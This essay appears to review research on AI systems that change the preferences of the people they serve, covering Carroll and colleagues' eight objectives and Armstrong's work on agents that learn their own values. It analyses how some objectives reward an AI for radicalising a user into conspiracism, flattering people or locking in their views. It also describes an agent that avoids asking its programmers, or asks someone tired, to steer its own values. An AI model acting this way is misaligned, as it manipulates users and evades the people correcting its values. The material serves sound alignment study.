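Here every step is evaluated with the same set of values, even steps at which the person no longer has them. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach. The situations in both of Ada's tables are ambiguous, because in each a different option is best by the orchard-owner's values than by the pasture-owner's.

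In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. At each step, natural Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to being influenced. Conspiracist Bob gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being influenced. Over three steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

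| What the AI does | Judged by natural Bob | Judged by conspiracist Bob | Judged by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always influences him | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The last figure is 100 because Bob rates the first step at −100 and the next two at 100 each. He rates the first step at −100 because he is still his natural self when the influence begins. With only two steps, influencing him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, but with three or more, influencing him has the higher total.

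Most people will say that natural Bob's view is the one to trust. Carroll and colleagues show that this judgement can't be derived from the formal structure of the case alone. They describe Diana, who is lying on the sofa looking at her phone, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Diana doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her case has the same rewards, states and probabilities as Bob's, so any rule based only on these must treat the two alike. Yet it seems much more acceptable to nudge Diana than to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

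One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the influence works by deceiving the person. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description. A fuller model could distinguish exercise from propaganda. But somebody would still have to decide which added facts made a change of values legitimate, and people whose values had changed might disagree with those whose values hadn't.

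Their other main example, adapted from a case of Derek Parfit's, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it at −10 at every step. Bob's case is self-endorsing, like Ada's second table, but Derek's is self-defeating, like her first, because he longs to be a poet now and would wish he weren't if he became one.

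### Eight objectives

Getting a recommendation requires choosing an objective, which scores each complete sequence of states, cognitive states and actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table below shows the recommendation under each one if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Values that judge each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His values at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
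| Final reward | His values at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | His values at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts | The values he would have had at that step without the AI | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | His values at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | His current values, counting only the next step | Leave alone | Influence |
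| Privileged | One set, chosen in advance | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could reach, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Real-time reward is the closest to Bykvist's diagonal rule, because each self judges only what happens while it exists. Maximising it gives a sensible result for Derek but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that learn to maximise a user's clicks over time have a similar objective. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for cases where there are only two possible reward functions and the AI can't undo the change from one to the other. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any average possible without it, then causing the change is always optimal for real-time reward over a long enough period.

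A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob's numbers are right, the AI should influence him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding up rewards over time and comparing them between his two selves, and that philosophers dispute both. Natural Bob could also insist on a penalty for being influenced that is large enough to outweigh any later gain. But conspiracist Bob could then raise his own figures, and neither would have a reason to stop.

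Final reward gives the AI even more freedom, because the views Bob starts with don't count at all. Influencing Bob is optimal even if there is only one step, since he will then rate being influenced at 100, compared with 10 for being left alone. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers creates a similar incentive, which may help explain why they flatter people. Derek's assistant makes him write poetry until the last step and then stops, presumably so that his ambitious self will approve of it all.

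An AI that judges outcomes by the person's initial values gains nothing by giving him values that are easier to satisfy. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot with this objective could encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when treatment began. Optimizing for initial values can also change a person's values as a side effect. Pushing Derek into poetry satisfies his original ambition but makes him miserable, and one can construct cases in which he ends up arbitrarily miserable.

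The natural-shifts objective uses the values a person would have come to hold without the AI, so it doesn't freeze his current ones. But it gives the AI no reason to help him improve on those values, and it doesn't help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious. The constrained version of real-time reward forbids the AI to alter how the person's values develop. This protects both men, but an AI tutor or therapist under this rule might be able to do very little, since changing what people care about is often part of the job.

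Shortening the AI's horizon to a single step removes any reward for slow manipulation, but some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets a better reaction than news today but leaves the user disillusioned tomorrow. A myopic system serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it, whereas a system with a longer horizon has an incentive not to. Changing the horizon therefore has no consistent effect. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them time to raise the reward, but it also makes the system account for their long-term drawbacks.

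A privileged reward function works well if somebody can identify the right one, and extrapolated volition is one proposal for doing so. But choosing the function means deciding which values to judge by, which is the original question. Pursuing the function can also lead the person away from the values it represents, as Derek's ambition does.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if every reachable self finds it at least as good as the AI's doing nothing:

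$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This resembles Adler's Unanimity Rule for fully informed advisors and shares its drawback, which is that one eccentric self can block an improvement. For Bob, Derek and Diana, only inaction qualifies. Bykvist's complaint about the monk also applies, because the selves with a veto include ones the person may never become. If the AI could hypnotise Ada into loving weeds, that possible Ada could veto help with her trees.

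ParetoUD doesn't always recommend inaction. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three and therefore drink two. ParetoUD recommends this because every possible Charlie rates the result at least as highly as leaving him alone. But the original Charlie rated his situation at −1, and the anxious one rates his at −5. Under the veto, each self compares outcomes only by its own standard, so the harm of becoming a self who worries more isn't counted. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

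They conclude from their analysis and earlier philosophy that there may be no "definitive notion of optimality" when preferences change. They haven't proved that no such notion exists, since someone could propose a ninth objective. But better information wouldn't remove the difficulty, because they already assume that every reward function and every effect of the AI is known. They remain cautiously optimistic about acceptable trade-offs. People help friends whose preferences are changing, in ways that most of us find acceptable, without a theory of which preferences count. Designers of AI systems may have to choose between adding value cautiously, which risks favouring inaction, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, which they could get wrong.

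### Why not make the values part of the world?

Bob's values are arguably facts about the world, so one could include them in its state. A single reward function would then depend on the enlarged state $\dot{s}_t=(s_t,\theta_t)$. This would make the model an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this can mean two things. The single function might score each step by the values the person has at that step. This is real-time reward, under which the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It also ignores $\theta_{t+1}$, the values he has after the step, without justification. Alternatively, the enlarged model might leave open how the reward should depend on $\theta$, in which case the question remains unanswered.

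They also prove that any of their objectives can become an ordinary decision problem. The state includes the whole history, and the only reward comes at the end and equals the objective's score for that history. So once someone has chosen an objective, the model has a single unchanging reward function. The proof works equally well for an objective that protects Bob and one that corrupts him, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

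Ranking whole histories solved several earlier problems, such as how to account for a promise, but it doesn't solve this one. In Ada's second table, one history contains an orchard and an Ada who loves it, and the other contains a pasture and an Ada who loves that. If she has a settled preference between these two histories now, one of them is best by her present ranking. But after planting the orchard she may rank them differently, and including her later mind in the histories doesn't determine whether to use her present ranking or her later one.

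Ada may have views about being changed as well as about fields. For example, she might welcome a love of orchards that grew out of experience and reject one that came from advertising. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such views only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. This would help if all her possible selves approved of the same changes, but not if the advertising also taught her to approve of changes caused by advertising.

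### From satisfying preferences to governing them

Later work has mostly accepted the problem and proposed different aims. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that alignment should concern how AI systems influence the way people's preferences develop, instead of whether they satisfy the preferences people already have. They want this development to be coherent, based on good information, free from manipulation, and endorsed by people on reflection, and to leave people able to act when they are uncertain.

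These conditions seem sensible, and would probably exclude what happens to Bob. They are less useful for Ada's second table, because an orchard-loving life and a pasture-loving life could both meet all of them. They also need someone to do the endorsing, and if that is the person who exists after the change, both of Ada's later selves will approve.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalised assistants for aiming at a user's currently inferred preferences without allowing for changes in the user or in society. Drawing on Carroll and colleagues' model, it treats rewards for acting against a user's "true" preferences as a failure of alignment. Carroll and colleagues are less sure that such preferences exist. They doubt that there is one correct way to combine a person's changing preferences, and think that nobody could access it in practice even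 if there were.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone's values have changed at all. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises training AI systems on a single snapshot of people's moral preferences and argues for following the same people over time. Repeated measurements can show whether and how someone's answers shift, but not whether the later answers deserve more weight.

Asking people what they want can affect their answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people are keener on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent figure for how many die. They also review evidence that choosing something tends to make people value it more, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Ada likes the orchard and the pasture equally, so she may be especially easy to influence by the choice and by the way someone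 asks her about it.

### An agent that steers what it learns

An agent that is still learning its values could use its choices to influence which values it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn what to value from the people around them. Such an agent already has some values while it is learning others, so it may have a reason to avoid certain questions, or to ask them of someone tired enough to give the answer it prefers.

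His example, borrowed from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that doesn't know whether it ought to value cake or death. It thinks the two are equally likely, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which have an expected value of half of 3, or 1.5.

Suppose the agent judges everything by its present values. If it asks, it is equally likely to learn that cake is right or that death is right. In the first case it bakes one cake, which is worth 0.5 by its present values. In the second it causes three deaths, which are worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, but causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

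This is a design mistake, and one can correct it by having the agent judge each possible future by the values that would be correct in that future. Asking is then worth half of 1 plus half of 3, which is 2, so the agent asks.

Suppose the agent can already predict that the programmers will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values will stay evenly divided and it will score 1.5 by causing three deaths. So it prefers not to ask, even though it expects the answer. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would strongly prefer to ask.

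Armstrong's remedy borrows a rule about evidence. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of something should already believe it. In the same way, an agent that knows what its values will become should already have them. Writing $C(u)$ for the claim that utility function $u$ is correct, he first requires that no action $a$ should change its expected probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))$$

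He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that follows this rule can still prefer not to learn what is right. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of either cake or death and only one of the other, and that it will find out which is which before it acts. It expects to hear that the right option is the harder one. This expectation doesn't make cake or death any more likely to be right, so it satisfies the rule. But after hearing this, the agent would have to choose the harder option and score 1, when it could expect to score 1.5 without hearing it. It would therefore still rather not hear. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact. He isn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement, or whether it is too strong to be useful.

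These cases are an exception to the rule that free information can't make an agent's prospects worse, because that rule assumes that learning won't change what the agent wants. They also differ from Ada's case. Armstrong's first agent treats its values as an unknown fact, so a prediction that it will come to favour cake is evidence that cake is better. Ada can predict that planting an orchard would make her love orchards without learning anything about which option is better. To adopt her expected future values now, she would first need to know which field she was going to choose.

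Armstrong's alternative drops the idea of correct values and compensates the agent for changing. When it switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, its score becomes

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The middle term subtracts what it expects to achieve by its new values, and the last term adds what it would have expected to achieve by its old ones if the change had failed. If those figures are 3 and 10, the agent loses 3 and gains 10, so it expects a total of 10 whether or not it changes. It pursues $u$ wholeheartedly until the switch and $v$ wholeheartedly afterwards, and has no reason to cause or prevent the switch.

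Armstrong admits that this has drawbacks. The agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values, and it might not bother to protect the mechanism that updates its values. If Ada were like this, she would strip the field bare today for a few extra apples, even if she knew she would want a pasture tomorrow. She would no longer try to influence which values she ended up with, but she would still rank the orchard and the pasture differently before and after the change. Armstrong leaves open which values such an agent should end up with, and describes this as a much bigger part of the problem.
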